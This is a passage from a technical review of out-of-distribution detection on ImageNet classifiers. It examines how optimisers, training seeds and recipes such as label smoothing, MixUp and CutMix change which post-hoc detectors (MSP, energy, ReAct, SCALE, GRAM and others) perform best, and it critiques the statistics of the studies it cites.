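A constant published for one network may not work well on another, because the best value depends on the scale of the network's features. Lee and Kang found that the one-constant detector worked best at 0.0761 on one ResNet-50 and at 0.0073 on another that differed only in its training recipe. Rescaling the constant for each network solved most of this problem. With a published value rescaled this way, the detector beat Mahalanobis++ on all 11 ImageNet backbones, though on average it was 0.05 points behind VarRatio.

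## Does the optimiser change which detector wins?

The optimiser can change which detector wins, at least on small networks, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens on ImageNet. The main direct test dates from 2020 and used tiny greyscale images. Its results varied a lot between networks trained with the same optimiser, and on ImageNet that kind of variation can reverse a ranking by itself.

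### How an optimiser could affect a detector

An optimiser is the algorithm that updates a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights $W$ a small step against the gradient $G$ of the training loss. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, $M$, and of its square, $V$, and uses them to give every weight a step of similar size:

$$\text{SGD:}\quad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G \qquad\qquad \text{Adam:}\quad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \frac{M}{\sqrt{V}+\epsilon}$$

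Many sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, and two optimisers may arrive at different ones. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser therefore affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. Two networks could have the same accuracy but differ in the features and confidences that detectors use.

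In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give an example involving weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Adam adds this pull to the gradient and then rescales the sum, while its variant AdamW applies the pull directly to the weights. When the researchers gradually replaced one form with the other in a small network trained on handwritten digits, the geometry of the last layer changed even though validation accuracy hardly moved.

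One of the quantities they measured bears on the choice between MSP and the energy score. Let $s = \sum_c w_c$ be the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over all $K$ classes. The average logit of an image with features $h$ is then

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{K}\, s^\top h + \bar b$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of the constants $b_c$. If $s$ is zero, the average logit is the same for every image. Otherwise, each image gets its own shift, which changes the energy score and the maximum logit but not MSP.

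Zhao and colleagues prove that SGD with weight decay drives $s$ to zero. The gradients for the classes add up to zero, so only weight decay acts on $s$. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so the updates need not cancel. In a small ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, $\lVert s \rVert^2/K$ ended at 0.0002 with SGD, 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW. The optimiser could therefore affect the energy score without affecting MSP. Zhao and colleagues did not test any detectors, so it is unclear whether the extra shift would help or harm detection.

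The features can differ too, even on ImageNet. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small vision transformers on ImageNet-1K with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives its update equal strength in every direction. Averaged over the layers, the features effectively used 1.9 directions with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. Differences this large probably affect Mahalanobis and ViM, because both depend on how features vary in different directions.

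### Seven optimisers on two small datasets

Abdelzad and colleagues directly tested how the optimiser affects detectors. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For each dataset they used seven optimisers: SGD, Adam, RMSprop, Adamax, Nadam, Adagrad and Adadelta. They trained five networks per optimiser from different random starting weights, and stopped each run when the validation loss had not improved for 10 epochs.

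Each dataset served as an OOD set for the other. The remaining OOD sets were Omniglot, which has characters from 50 alphabets, and two kinds of random noise. The seven detectors were MSP, ODIN without its change to the pixels, Mahalanobis, and four uncertainty measures. Of these four, entropy and margin use a single set of class probabilities, while MC-dropout and mutual information run the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off. Mahalanobis used the logits here instead of the penultimate features, so its results may not carry over to the version in ImageNet benchmarks.

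In their most striking result, changing the optimiser reversed which detector did better. With Fashion-MNIST as the ID data and uniform noise as the OOD set, Mahalanobis had a much higher AUROC than MSP on a network trained with SGD, but a lower one on a network trained with Adamax. They found a similar reversal on MNIST between Adadelta and Adamax.

The Adamax network was the least accurate of the seven on Fashion-MNIST, at 95.60% compared with 97.05% for SGD, although the paper presents the networks as nearly equal in accuracy. The accuracies also look too high for test images. On MNIST they reach 99.98%, or two mistakes in 10,000 digits, which is very unlikely for a network this small on new images. If these are really training accuracies, the gap between Adamax and SGD could be larger on new images.

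No optimiser was best in every case. By FPR95, Nadam was among the top two for six of the seven detectors on MNIST, and RMSprop was for five of the seven on Fashion-MNIST. Abdelzad and colleagues suggest that each detector depends on different properties of the network. For instance, Mahalanobis needs features that follow a Gaussian distribution, while MSP needs confident predictions. They looked for statistical patterns in the features that would explain the results but found none.

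### A score for robustness to the optimiser

Abdelzad and colleagues wanted to compare detectors without depending on one optimiser, so they combined the results from all seven into a single score. Let $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ be the mean and standard deviation of a measure over the five networks trained with optimiser $t$. Each optimiser gets a weight inversely proportional to its standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero):

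$$w_t = \frac{1/\sigma_t}{\sum_u 1/\sigma_u}$$

They then treat the results as a weighted mixture, with the mean and variance

$$\mu = \sum_t w_t\, \mu_t \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_t w_t \left[\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t - \mu)^2\right]$$

The variance includes both the spread within each optimiser and the differences between optimisers. The final score is the coefficient of variation, $\sigma/\mu$, and lower is better.

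Dividing by the mean makes some sense for AUROC, where a high mean lowers the score. For FPR95 it would favour detectors with high error, so Abdelzad and colleagues multiply by the mean instead. The table shows why this was necessary, using four of their detectors with MNIST as the ID data and Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. The last column shows another possible remedy, dividing by the share of OOD images that the detector rejects.

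| Detector | Mean FPR95 (%) | Standard deviation | $\sigma/\mu$ | $\sigma \times \mu$ | $\sigma/(100-\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 8.7 | 0.018 |
| MC-dropout | 8.2 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 17.1 | 0.023 |
| MSP | 8.6 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 20.3 | 0.026 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.7 | 5.7 | 0.09 | 366.0 | 0.160 |

Dividing by the mean would rank ODIN worst and Mahalanobis best, even though Mahalanobis accepts almost two thirds of the OOD images. Multiplying puts the four detectors in a sensible order.

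But multiplying does not solve the problem in general. A detector whose results never change has a standard deviation of zero, so it gets a perfect score however bad those results are. AUROC has the same problem, since a detector that always performs at chance would have a coefficient of variation of zero.

Something close to this happened in their own results, with Fashion-MNIST as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD set. MSP's detection error was exactly 50% on all five networks trained with Adagrad, but its mean FPR95 on the same networks was 87.0%, which implies an error of about 46%. The 50% is probably an artefact of how they chose the threshold.

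Adagrad received almost all the weight because its standard deviation was zero. The weighted mean for MSP is 49.99%, while the plain mean over the seven optimisers is 44.6%. MSP's score, about 14, is the second best of the seven detectors. Mutual information, with a mean error of only 26.6%, scores about 165. MSP ranks sixth by FPR95, which should give the same order as detection error.

Even without such accidents, the weights are hard to justify. In the first comparison above, Nadam gets 30% of the weight for MSP and Adam gets 7%, because the Nadam networks happened to give more consistent results. Someone who trains with Adam would learn more from a table of the mean and spread for each optimiser.

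Abdelzad and colleagues used the score with FPR95 and found ODIN best on four of the eight pairs of ID and OOD data, mutual information on two, and Mahalanobis and MC-dropout on one each. Some of the changes between pairs are too large for the optimiser to matter much. Mahalanobis had a mean FPR95 of 64.7% with MNIST as the ID data and Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data, but 9.9% when the two were swapped. The same swap raised the mean FPR95 of MSP from 8.6% to 77.4%.

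### Optimiser or chance?

The five Adam networks in the MNIST experiment differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Yet with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set, MSP's FPR95 on these networks was 7.5%, 7.6%, 10.2%, 15.3% and 16.5%. The mean FPR95s for the seven optimisers covered a smaller range, from 7.2% for SGD to 11.4% for Adam.

Means of five runs differ by chance even if the optimiser has no effect. The variation between runs with the same optimiser suggests that chance alone would give these means a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and the observed value is 1.3. In an analysis of variance, the ratio of the observed variance to the variance expected by chance is 1.17, and it would have to reach about 2.45 to be significant at the 5% level. These results therefore provide no evidence that the optimiser affects MSP.

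With the datasets swapped, the evidence is a little stronger. The means range from 71.4% for Adam to 87.0% for Adagrad, and the ratio is 2.46, right at the limit. Most of this comes from Adagrad, and the ratio drops to 1.25 without it.

A real difference between optimisers might also come from their settings. Abdelzad and colleagues ran each optimiser with one set of recommended values, such as a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum for SGD, and acknowledge that other values might change some results. A poor result for Adagrad, for example, could come from a learning rate that did not suit this network.

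The reversal between MSP and Mahalanobis on noise could still be a real effect of the optimiser. But it appears to come from one network per optimiser, and retraining with the same optimiser might also have reversed the order.

### Five training runs on ImageNet

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much retraining affects detection results on ImageNet-1K. They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, five times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%. They then ran several detectors on Huang and Li's four outside sets. One of these detectors, RankFeat, removes the strongest component from the features before computing the logits.

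The table gives the lowest and highest FPR95 over the five networks, in percent.

| Detector | Plants | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.7–61.0 | 68.8–71.1 | 70.9–74.1 | 64.4–67.9 |
| ODIN | 50.6–58.1 | 55.8–60.3 | 60.8–65.8 | 51.8–55.1 |
| Energy | 52.9–60.9 | 53.3–57.9 | 59.8–64.4 | 49.9–53.6 |
| GradNorm | 66.9–77.1 | 68.3–73.7 | 75.7–81.2 | 63.3–66.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4–93.3 | 82.1–86.8 | 81.0–85.5 | 43.6–65.2 |
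| RankFeat | 46.6–84.7 | 34.7–75.5 | 50.7–80.0 | 22.5–49.9 |

The detectors that use the output layer vary by 2 to 8 points on each set. RankFeat varies by 27 to 41 points. Mahalanobis varies by almost 22 points on Textures but by less than 5 on the other three sets.

RankFeat's performance still varies between networks after averaging over the four sets, because if it works well with a network on one set, it tends to work well with that network on the others. The next table gives the mean FPR95 for each network.

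| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.7 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| Energy | 57.6 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| RankFeat | 66.3 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 43.1 |

RankFeat beats energy by 14 points on network 5, but on network 4 it is 14 points worse than energy and also worse than MSP. A researcher who had trained only one of these networks would have reported a different winner depending on which one it was. Over all five networks, the two detectors are almost level, at 55.4% for RankFeat and 56.2% for energy.

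The comparison between energy and MSP is far more stable. Energy has the lower FPR95 on every test set with every network, and its mean FPR95 is 9.9 to 11.5 points lower than MSP's. The two detectors' results rise and fall together, so much of the variation cancels when both run on the same network. The reliability of a ranking from one network therefore depends on which detectors it compares.

Fang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks with different seeds. The standard deviation of FPR95 on a single test set was between 0.3 and 1.8 points for MSP and between 0.6 and 1.7 for energy. Most ImageNet comparisons don't report this variation because they use a single downloaded network. AutoFOLD-A's tiny lead over ASH in the results of Park and colleagues could easily disappear with another seed.

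Across three training runs of a small vision transformer, the output-layer detectors' scores varied by less than 5 points on every test set, but RankFeat's still ranged from 52.4% to 68.1% on Textures.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose averaging the logits or features of several networks before computing the score. Averaging four DenseNets cut RankFeat's mean FPR95 on the plants from 63.1% to 40.9%, and its standard deviation from 14.0 to 5.4 points. The lower mean is a real gain, though it takes four times the computation. Stability improved less than the drop in standard deviation implies, because any two groups of four drawn from the same five networks share at least three.

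### Has anyone compared optimisers on ImageNet?

No published study seems to have trained one architecture on ImageNet-1K with several separately tuned optimisers and then compared OOD detectors on the resulting networks. Krumpl and colleagues come closest in scale, with 56 ResNet-50 networks, but they compared whole training strategies, which differ in much more than the optimiser.

Several papers since 2024 address part of this question. Two measure detection, but on small images. Both study optimisers designed to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect it. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) compares its optimiser with SGD and others on CIFAR classifiers, using house numbers as the OOD set. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines an optimiser of this kind with adversarial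 training and a new way of arranging the features. Removing the special optimiser raised mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 4.67 points, to 32.35%, with little change in AUROC. This is a sizeable effect, but it only shows what the optimiser adds to one method.

More studies measure how accurately a network classifies unfamiliar-looking examples of known classes. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained over 20,000 models. When they matched models by accuracy on ordinary data, those trained with SGD and its relatives did better on shifted data than those trained with Adam or RMSprop in 11 of 12 tasks. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) found that an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss beat Adam by 0.5 to 1.0 points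 of accuracy on four shifted datasets.

Ruan and colleagues found that Muon had the highest mean accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C with both architectures they tried. SGD beat Adam with a ResNet-18, but the order reversed with a vision transformer. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon outperformed AdamW by roughly 2% when a simple classifier used features learned without labels.

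Muon's results in classifying altered images of known classes don't show that it would also be better for OOD detection, which is a different task. Features that transfer well to new tasks might help detectors, since they describe more than the training classes require, but someone would have to test that.

### When a paper copies its baselines

The optimiser can also mislead readers when a paper proposes a new way of training a network for OOD detection. Retraining the older methods on ImageNet is expensive, so it is tempting to copy their results from an earlier paper. If the earlier paper used SGD and the new method uses AdamW, the comparison changes two things at once. Writing $F$ for mean FPR95, the apparent improvement is

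$$F_{\text{old, SGD}} - F_{\text{new, AdamW}} = \left[F_{\text{old, SGD}} - F_{\text{old, AdamW}}\right] + \left[F_{\text{old, AdamW}} - F_{\text{new, AdamW}}\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the optimiser on the old method, and only the second is the effect of the new method. Suppose the old method's copied result is 50% and the new method reaches 45%. If the old method would have reached 46% with AdamW, four of the five points come from the optimiser. Differences in augmentation, loss or training schedule can cause the same confusion.

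Copying results is much safer when the post-hoc detectors all use the same downloaded network, as in the ImageNet comparison by Park and colleagues, because the optimiser is then the same for all of them.

One method's apparent advantage over another can disappear when both are retrained in the same way. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared several methods that use OOD images in training and found similar results when all of them were trained identically.

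The remedy is to train both the old and the new method with both SGD and AdamW. Retraining only the old method with AdamW would be enough to isolate the new method's effect under AdamW, but training the new method with SGD shows whether it also helps with that optimiser.

Each optimiser needs its own tuning, because a learning rate that suits SGD may be far too high for Adam. Ruan and colleagues set a good example by keeping the architecture, data and number of epochs the same, tuning the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimiser, and training with three seeds. For OOD detection, the tuning should use accuracy on ID validation images, because tuning on the OOD test sets would favour whichever optimiser had more settings to try.

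The report also needs to give the range of settings searched. When $\epsilon$ is very large, it outweighs $\sqrt{V}$ in Adam's formula, so all the gradients are divided by nearly the same number. Naganuma and colleagues point out that Adam then behaves like SGD with momentum, so a broad enough search could make the two optimisers equivalent. They therefore limited $\epsilon$ to values that keep Adam distinct from SGD.

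Networks trained with different optimisers on equal budgets may still differ in accuracy, which can affect MSP in particular. Comparing networks matched for accuracy, as Naganuma and colleagues did, avoids this problem but tests something slightly different, since it may pair a well-trained network from one optimiser with a mediocre one from another. Reporting both comparisons takes little extra work once the networks are trained.

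To find out whether the optimiser changes which detector wins, researchers should run every detector on every network and record the lead of one detector over another each time. If these leads have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$ between training runs, and each optimiser has $n$ runs, the difference between two optimisers' mean leads has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sigma_d \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

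On the five DenseNets, $\sigma_d$ was 0.7 points for energy against MSP, so five runs per optimiser would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. For RankFeat against energy, $\sigma_d$ was 11.9 points, so the standard error would be about 7.5 points. Five runs would then be enough to detect only a very large effect of the optimiser, and reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 70 runs per optimiser.

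## How does the rest of the training recipe change the ranking?

Changing the training recipe can reverse detector rankings even when the architecture and training images stay the same. The main evidence comes from Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ResNet-50 networks. Detectors that reshape a network's activations did very well on the standard network but often did much worse on networks trained with modern recipes, which mix training images or soften their labels.

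### Fifty-six versions of one network

Two downloaded networks usually differ in several ways that could help or harm a detector, such as their number of features, activation function and accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, so differences in detection must come from the recipe or from chance during training.

They collected existing networks, none of which anyone had optimised for OOD detection.

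| Group | Networks | What the recipe does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | follows the original ResNet-50 recipe |
| Adversarial training | 15 | trains on images altered to mislead the network |
| Augmentation | 22 | alters or mixes the training images |
| Contrastive or self-supervised | 7 | learns the features first, then trains the last layer on labels |
| Improved recipes | 10 | combine several changes to raise accuracy |
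| Random filters | 1 | leaves the spatial filters at random values |

The eight OOD sets fall into four categories. The near-OOD and far-OOD categories contain the five sets from OpenOOD v1.5, the "extreme" category contains MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the synthetic category contains NINCO's unit tests.

Published constants for detectors such as ReAct usually suit the standard recipe, so Krumpl and colleagues retuned them for each network using held-out ID and OOD images. An outdated constant is therefore unlikely to explain a detector's failure on a new recipe in this study, though they tried only a handful of values for each constant.

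### Does a more accurate network detect better?

Among these networks, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network, at 76.19%, and then fell slightly, although many researchers assume that a more accurate classifier makes OOD detection easier. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 in the lower range and −0.082 from the standard network upwards. The correlation over the whole range, 0.04, doesn't show this change in direction.

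The rise comes mostly from adversarial training. A network from that group trained with no alterations to its images had an accuracy of 75.90% and a mean FPR95 of 42.27% over all detectors and OOD sets. With one of the strongest alterations, accuracy fell to 56.15% and mean FPR95 rose to 71.33%. Adversarial training also shrinks the gaps between logits, so it could harm detection directly rather than through lower accuracy.

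Results from other networks also suggest that accuracy is not the cause. A network trained only on restyled ImageNet pictures had an accuracy of 60.22% and a mean FPR95 of 47.16%, while an adversarially trained network with slightly higher accuracy, 62.86%, had a mean FPR95 of 65.71%. In the self-supervised group, training with MoCo v3 for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy from 68.99% to 74.62% but barely changed mean FPR95, which went from 50.33% to 49.76%.

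The correlation of −0.082 is very weak. Squaring it shows that accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the AUROC ranks. Krumpl and colleagues report that it is highly significant, but a correlation this small would be far from significant with only 27 networks in that range. They must have counted each combination of network, detector and OOD data as a separate observation, although results from the same network are not independent.

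Using individual results also makes the decline look smaller than it is, because large differences between detectors and between OOD sets obscure it. Averaging each network's results first gives a rank correlation of about −0.54 across the 26 networks more accurate than the standard one. Even this is not strong evidence about accuracy itself, because the most accurate networks come from a few recipes that share many ingredients.

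At nearly equal accuracy, the recipe still makes a large difference:

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63 | 40.78 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 52.89 |
| timm A3 | 77.45 | 72.55 |

AugMix combines several altered versions of the same image, while MixUp blends different images. A3 is one of the improved recipes from timm, a library of image models.

Calibration, the match between a network's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy, does not predict detection performance well either. Calibration error had a rank correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, and most of that correlation again came from adversarial training.

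### What an interaction means for a ranking

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to find out where the differences in AUROC come from. It splits each result into an overall mean, effects of the network $n$, the detector $d$ and the OOD category $c$, and interactions between them:

$$y_{ndc} = \mu + N_n + D_d + C_c + (ND)_{nd} + (NC)_{nc} + (DC)_{dc} + (NDC)_{ndc} + \text{residual}$$

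The interaction between network and detector is what remains of their joint average after accounting for how good each is in general:

$$(ND)_{nd} = \bar y_{nd} - \bar y_n - \bar y_d + \bar y$$

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Network and detector together | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Detector and category together | 5.30 |
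| Network and category together | 3.39 |
| All three together | 8.66 |
| Residual | 10.62 |

The largest share, for the OOD category, does not affect which detector wins overall. A hard category lowers every detector's AUROC by the same amount in this term, and a poor network does the same. Without interactions, the margin between any two detectors would be the same on every network, so one network would be enough to rank them.

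Results on the iNaturalist plants show that this is far from true. The table gives FPR95 in percent. TorchVision 2 is the training recipe for the newer ResNet-50 in PyTorch's image library. It combines MixUp, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), label smoothing and other changes.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct | ReAct's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 | 13.87 |
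| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 | 17.24 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 | 12.42 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 | −11.03 |

ReAct is better than the maximum logit on the standard network, but on the TorchVision 2 network it is 11 points worse and accepts almost nine in ten plant images.

When a benchmark averages over the OOD categories and uses one network, the ranking depends on the detector term and on the interaction between network and detector. These terms account for 7.08% and 21.05% of the variance, so about three quarters of the variance behind such a ranking is specific to the network used. A detector's lead on one network is therefore poor evidence that it leads on networks in general.

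Some of that interaction could be chance. Each recipe has only one network, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the variation between training runs described in the previous section. The residual comes from differences between OOD sets in the same category, so it doesn't measure this variation.

Krumpl and colleagues also repeated the analysis leaving out one category at a time. Without near-OOD, the interaction's share rose to 33.4% (a table in their supplement has 33.87%), and they argue that near-OOD images had hidden part of the interaction by being hard for every detector. However, most of the increase arises because the shares have to add up to 100%. Without near-OOD, the OOD category's share falls below 7%, which would have raised the interaction's share to about 30% even if everything else had stayed the same size. The interaction's share fell to 16.51% without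 far-OOD and to 19.79% without the extreme sets, so it remained substantial in every version.

An earlier comparison of ResNet-50 networks had already found such reversals. Zhu and colleagues tested several recipes on eight OOD sets. GradNorm beat ViM on a network trained with added noise but lost to it on one trained with AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image changes found by an automatic search. MSP and KNN did best on a network that had learned from the outputs of other networks and was more than 80% accurate. This does not necessarily contradict the decline at high accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues also wanted detectors to reject misclassified images, and a more accurate network produces fewer of those.

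### Specialists and steadier detectors

To compare detectors across recipes, Krumpl and colleagues ranked all 21 on each network by mean AUROC and then averaged the ranks. The detectors differed significantly in a Friedman test. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM, a 2020 detector that few recent papers treat as a serious competitor, had a mean rank of 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). NNGuide, ASH and fDBD were also near the top, while MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors.

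The intervals for SCALE and GRAM overlap, so SCALE's lead is not secure. Judging by the interval widths, SCALE's rank also varied more from network to network than GRAM's, with a standard deviation of about 4 places compared with about 2.7.

ReAct, SCALE and ASH all performed best, or nearly best, on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted these detectors to that network, since they usually develop and test new ones on it. The usual ImageNet benchmark encourages this, because Zhang and colleagues rank post-hoc detectors on a standard ResNet-50. But good results on the standard network don't fully explain a detector's specialisation, because DICE and GradNorm also peaked there and were weak overall.

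GRAM and fDBD depend less on the recipe. On average, GRAM's AUROC was 1.74 points lower than on the standard network, with a spread of 3.24 points, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower, with a spread of 2.38. GRAM's correlations between channels and fDBD's distances to the class boundaries rely less on the absolute size of the activations. GRAM's good result also depends on the version of the OpenOOD code. Krumpl and colleagues chose one in which GRAM uses the intermediate layers, as its inventors intended.

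SCALE still had the best mean rank despite its failures, and an operator who uses the standard network has good reason to prefer it over a steadier detector. For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, or a separate test on the network in question.

The mean rank depends on which networks were available. More than a quarter of the 56 networks come from adversarial training, and most of these differ only in how strongly the training images were altered. Another collection of recipes could easily put GRAM ahead of SCALE. Someone using a TorchVision 2 network also learns little from SCALE's rank on adversarially trained networks.

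### How softer labels change the logits

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The loss keeps falling as the logit of the correct class rises above the others, so training pushes the two ever further apart. Label smoothing replaces the label with

$$t_c = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{K} \text{ for the correct class}, \qquad t_j = \frac{\alpha}{K} \text{ for the others}$$

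where $K$ is the number of classes. The loss is now lowest when the softmax probabilities equal these targets, which happens at a finite gap between the logits:

$$z_c - z_j = \log\frac{t_c}{t_j} = \log\left[1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right]$$

With 1,000 classes and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the gap is $\log 9{,}001$, or about 9.1. Any larger gap raises the loss, so training limits the high logits that would otherwise distinguish familiar images.

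Label smoothing also holds some images back more than others. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, compared the training gradients with and without it. The extra downward push on the largest logit is

$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the network's prediction is wrong. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.0999 if the prediction is certainly right and practically zero if it is certainly wrong. Correct predictions therefore lose confidence and wrong ones mostly keep theirs. *MaxSup* (2025) describes a further problem with misclassified training images, where label smoothing lowers the logit of the correct class and so widens the gap to the wrong class above it.

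Xia and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with simple recipes that differed only in $\alpha$. In one test, they combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest top probability. With ordinary labels, 168 of the 9,088 accepted images were misclassified. That number rose to 470 with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and to 905 with an $\alpha$ of 0.3. The error rate rose most for the sketches, from 6.4% to 27.4%.

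This experiment measures the rejection of misclassified images, not OOD detection. But if unfamiliar images behave like misclassified ones, label smoothing should bring their scores closer to those of ID images. It might also move the maximum logit below MSP in the ranking, because among ImageNet images with the same top probability, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had a higher maximum logit for wrong predictions than for correct ones. With ordinary labels, there was little difference.

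Two older studies directly measured how label smoothing affects OOD detection and reached opposite conclusions for different detectors. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing made detection worse at every strength, and that more smoothing did more harm. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that smoothing improved a nearest-neighbour detector, because it draws the features of images in the same class closer together.

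MixUp softens labels by blending two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\bar x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j \qquad\qquad \bar y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the network should give the first class a probability of 80% and the second 20%. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *RegMixup* that with this method, a network is almost never trained on an unmixed image. It learns to spread its probability over several classes whatever the input, so ID and OOD images both get uncertain predictions and become harder to separate.

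On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, MixUp raised accuracy from 96.14% to 97.01% but lowered AUROC on house numbers from 96.00% to 87.53%. When Pinto and colleagues added the ordinary loss on unmixed images to each training step, a method they call RegMixup, AUROC rose to 96.72%. This supports their explanation, although RegMixup also blends the mixed images more evenly.

The same comparison on ImageNet showed hardly any effect when ImageNet-O was the OOD set. A ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 55.97% with ordinary training, 55.54% with MixUp and 57.05% with RegMixup. ImageNet-O is a poor test of the difference because its builders selected images that fool a ResNet-50, so all three results are close to chance. Averaged over the detectors and OOD sets of Krumpl and colleagues, FPR95 was 42.05% for the standard network, 52.89% for MixUp and 45.87% for RegMixup. These results fit the CIFAR result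 much better.

CutMix sets each label's proportion by the area that its image covers. *CutMix* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reported better OOD detection than with ordinary training or MixUp, with the greatest improvement on random noise. On ImageNet, however, Krumpl and colleagues found that CutMix did worse than both, with a mean FPR95 of 58.89%. The 2019 test used a different architecture, different OOD sets and a single detector based on the network's predictions. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

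Krumpl and colleagues also found that, on most networks, detectors separate OOD images from correctly classified ID images more easily than from misclassified ones, by about ten points of AUROC. With MixUp or CutMix, this difference nearly disappeared for all 21 detectors. The scores of correctly classified images had probably moved closer to those of misclassified ones, as one would expect from softer labels.

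### Why capping activations stops working

The training recipe also changes the penultimate features. Krumpl and colleagues compared the standard network with networks trained with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. MixUp reduced the variance of the features and the length of the feature vectors, and concentrated the variation in fewer directions. CutMix had slightly stronger effects and also left more activations near zero. With TorchVision 2, both variance and length collapsed, and the share of activations below 0.001 rose more than 100-fold.

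ReAct relies on a pattern in the standard network, where ID images activate the features fairly evenly, while OOD images tend to have lower activations on average but a few very large ones. Suppose an ID image has the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), an OOD image has (0, 0, 0, 4), and the logit of the top class is their sum. Both logits are 4, so the maximum logit doesn't separate the images. Capping each activation at 1.5 leaves the ID image's logit at 4 and reduces the OOD image's logit to 1.5.

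If a new recipe makes the features sparse, the ID image may also have a pattern like (4, 0, 0, 0). The cap then reduces both logits to 1.5, and raising or lowering the cap does not help. On a real network, capping can make detection worse, because the large activations of ID images now carry much of the evidence for their class. That may be why ReAct fell behind the uncapped maximum logit on the TorchVision 2 network.

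SCALE depends on a related pattern. If $Q$ is the sum of an image's activations and $Q_p$ is the sum of the largest ones, above the chosen percentile, SCALE multiplies all the features by $e^{Q/Q_p}$. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets out the condition under which this helps:

$$\frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}} < \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}}$$

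Scaling helps only if the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID images than for OOD images. If the shares are 50% and 60%, for example, the scaling factors are 7.4 and 5.3, so ID images get a larger boost. If the largest activations make up nearly all of the total for both, both factors are about 2.7 and scaling no longer helps to separate them. If the share is larger for ID images, scaling makes detection worse.

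The proof behind this condition assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero, and that activations for ID images have a higher mean than those for OOD images but the same variance. The theory behind ReAct also uses the Gaussian assumption. Krumpl and colleagues found patterns that make these assumptions doubtful for modern training recipes, but they did not check SCALE's condition on each network.

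Shorter feature vectors alone do not affect KNN, because it first rescales all vectors to the same length. Relative Mahalanobis measures distances relative to the spread of the features, so shrinking all features by the same factor does not affect it either. A change in the arrangement of the features can still affect both methods, but they depend much less than ReAct does on the size of individual activations.

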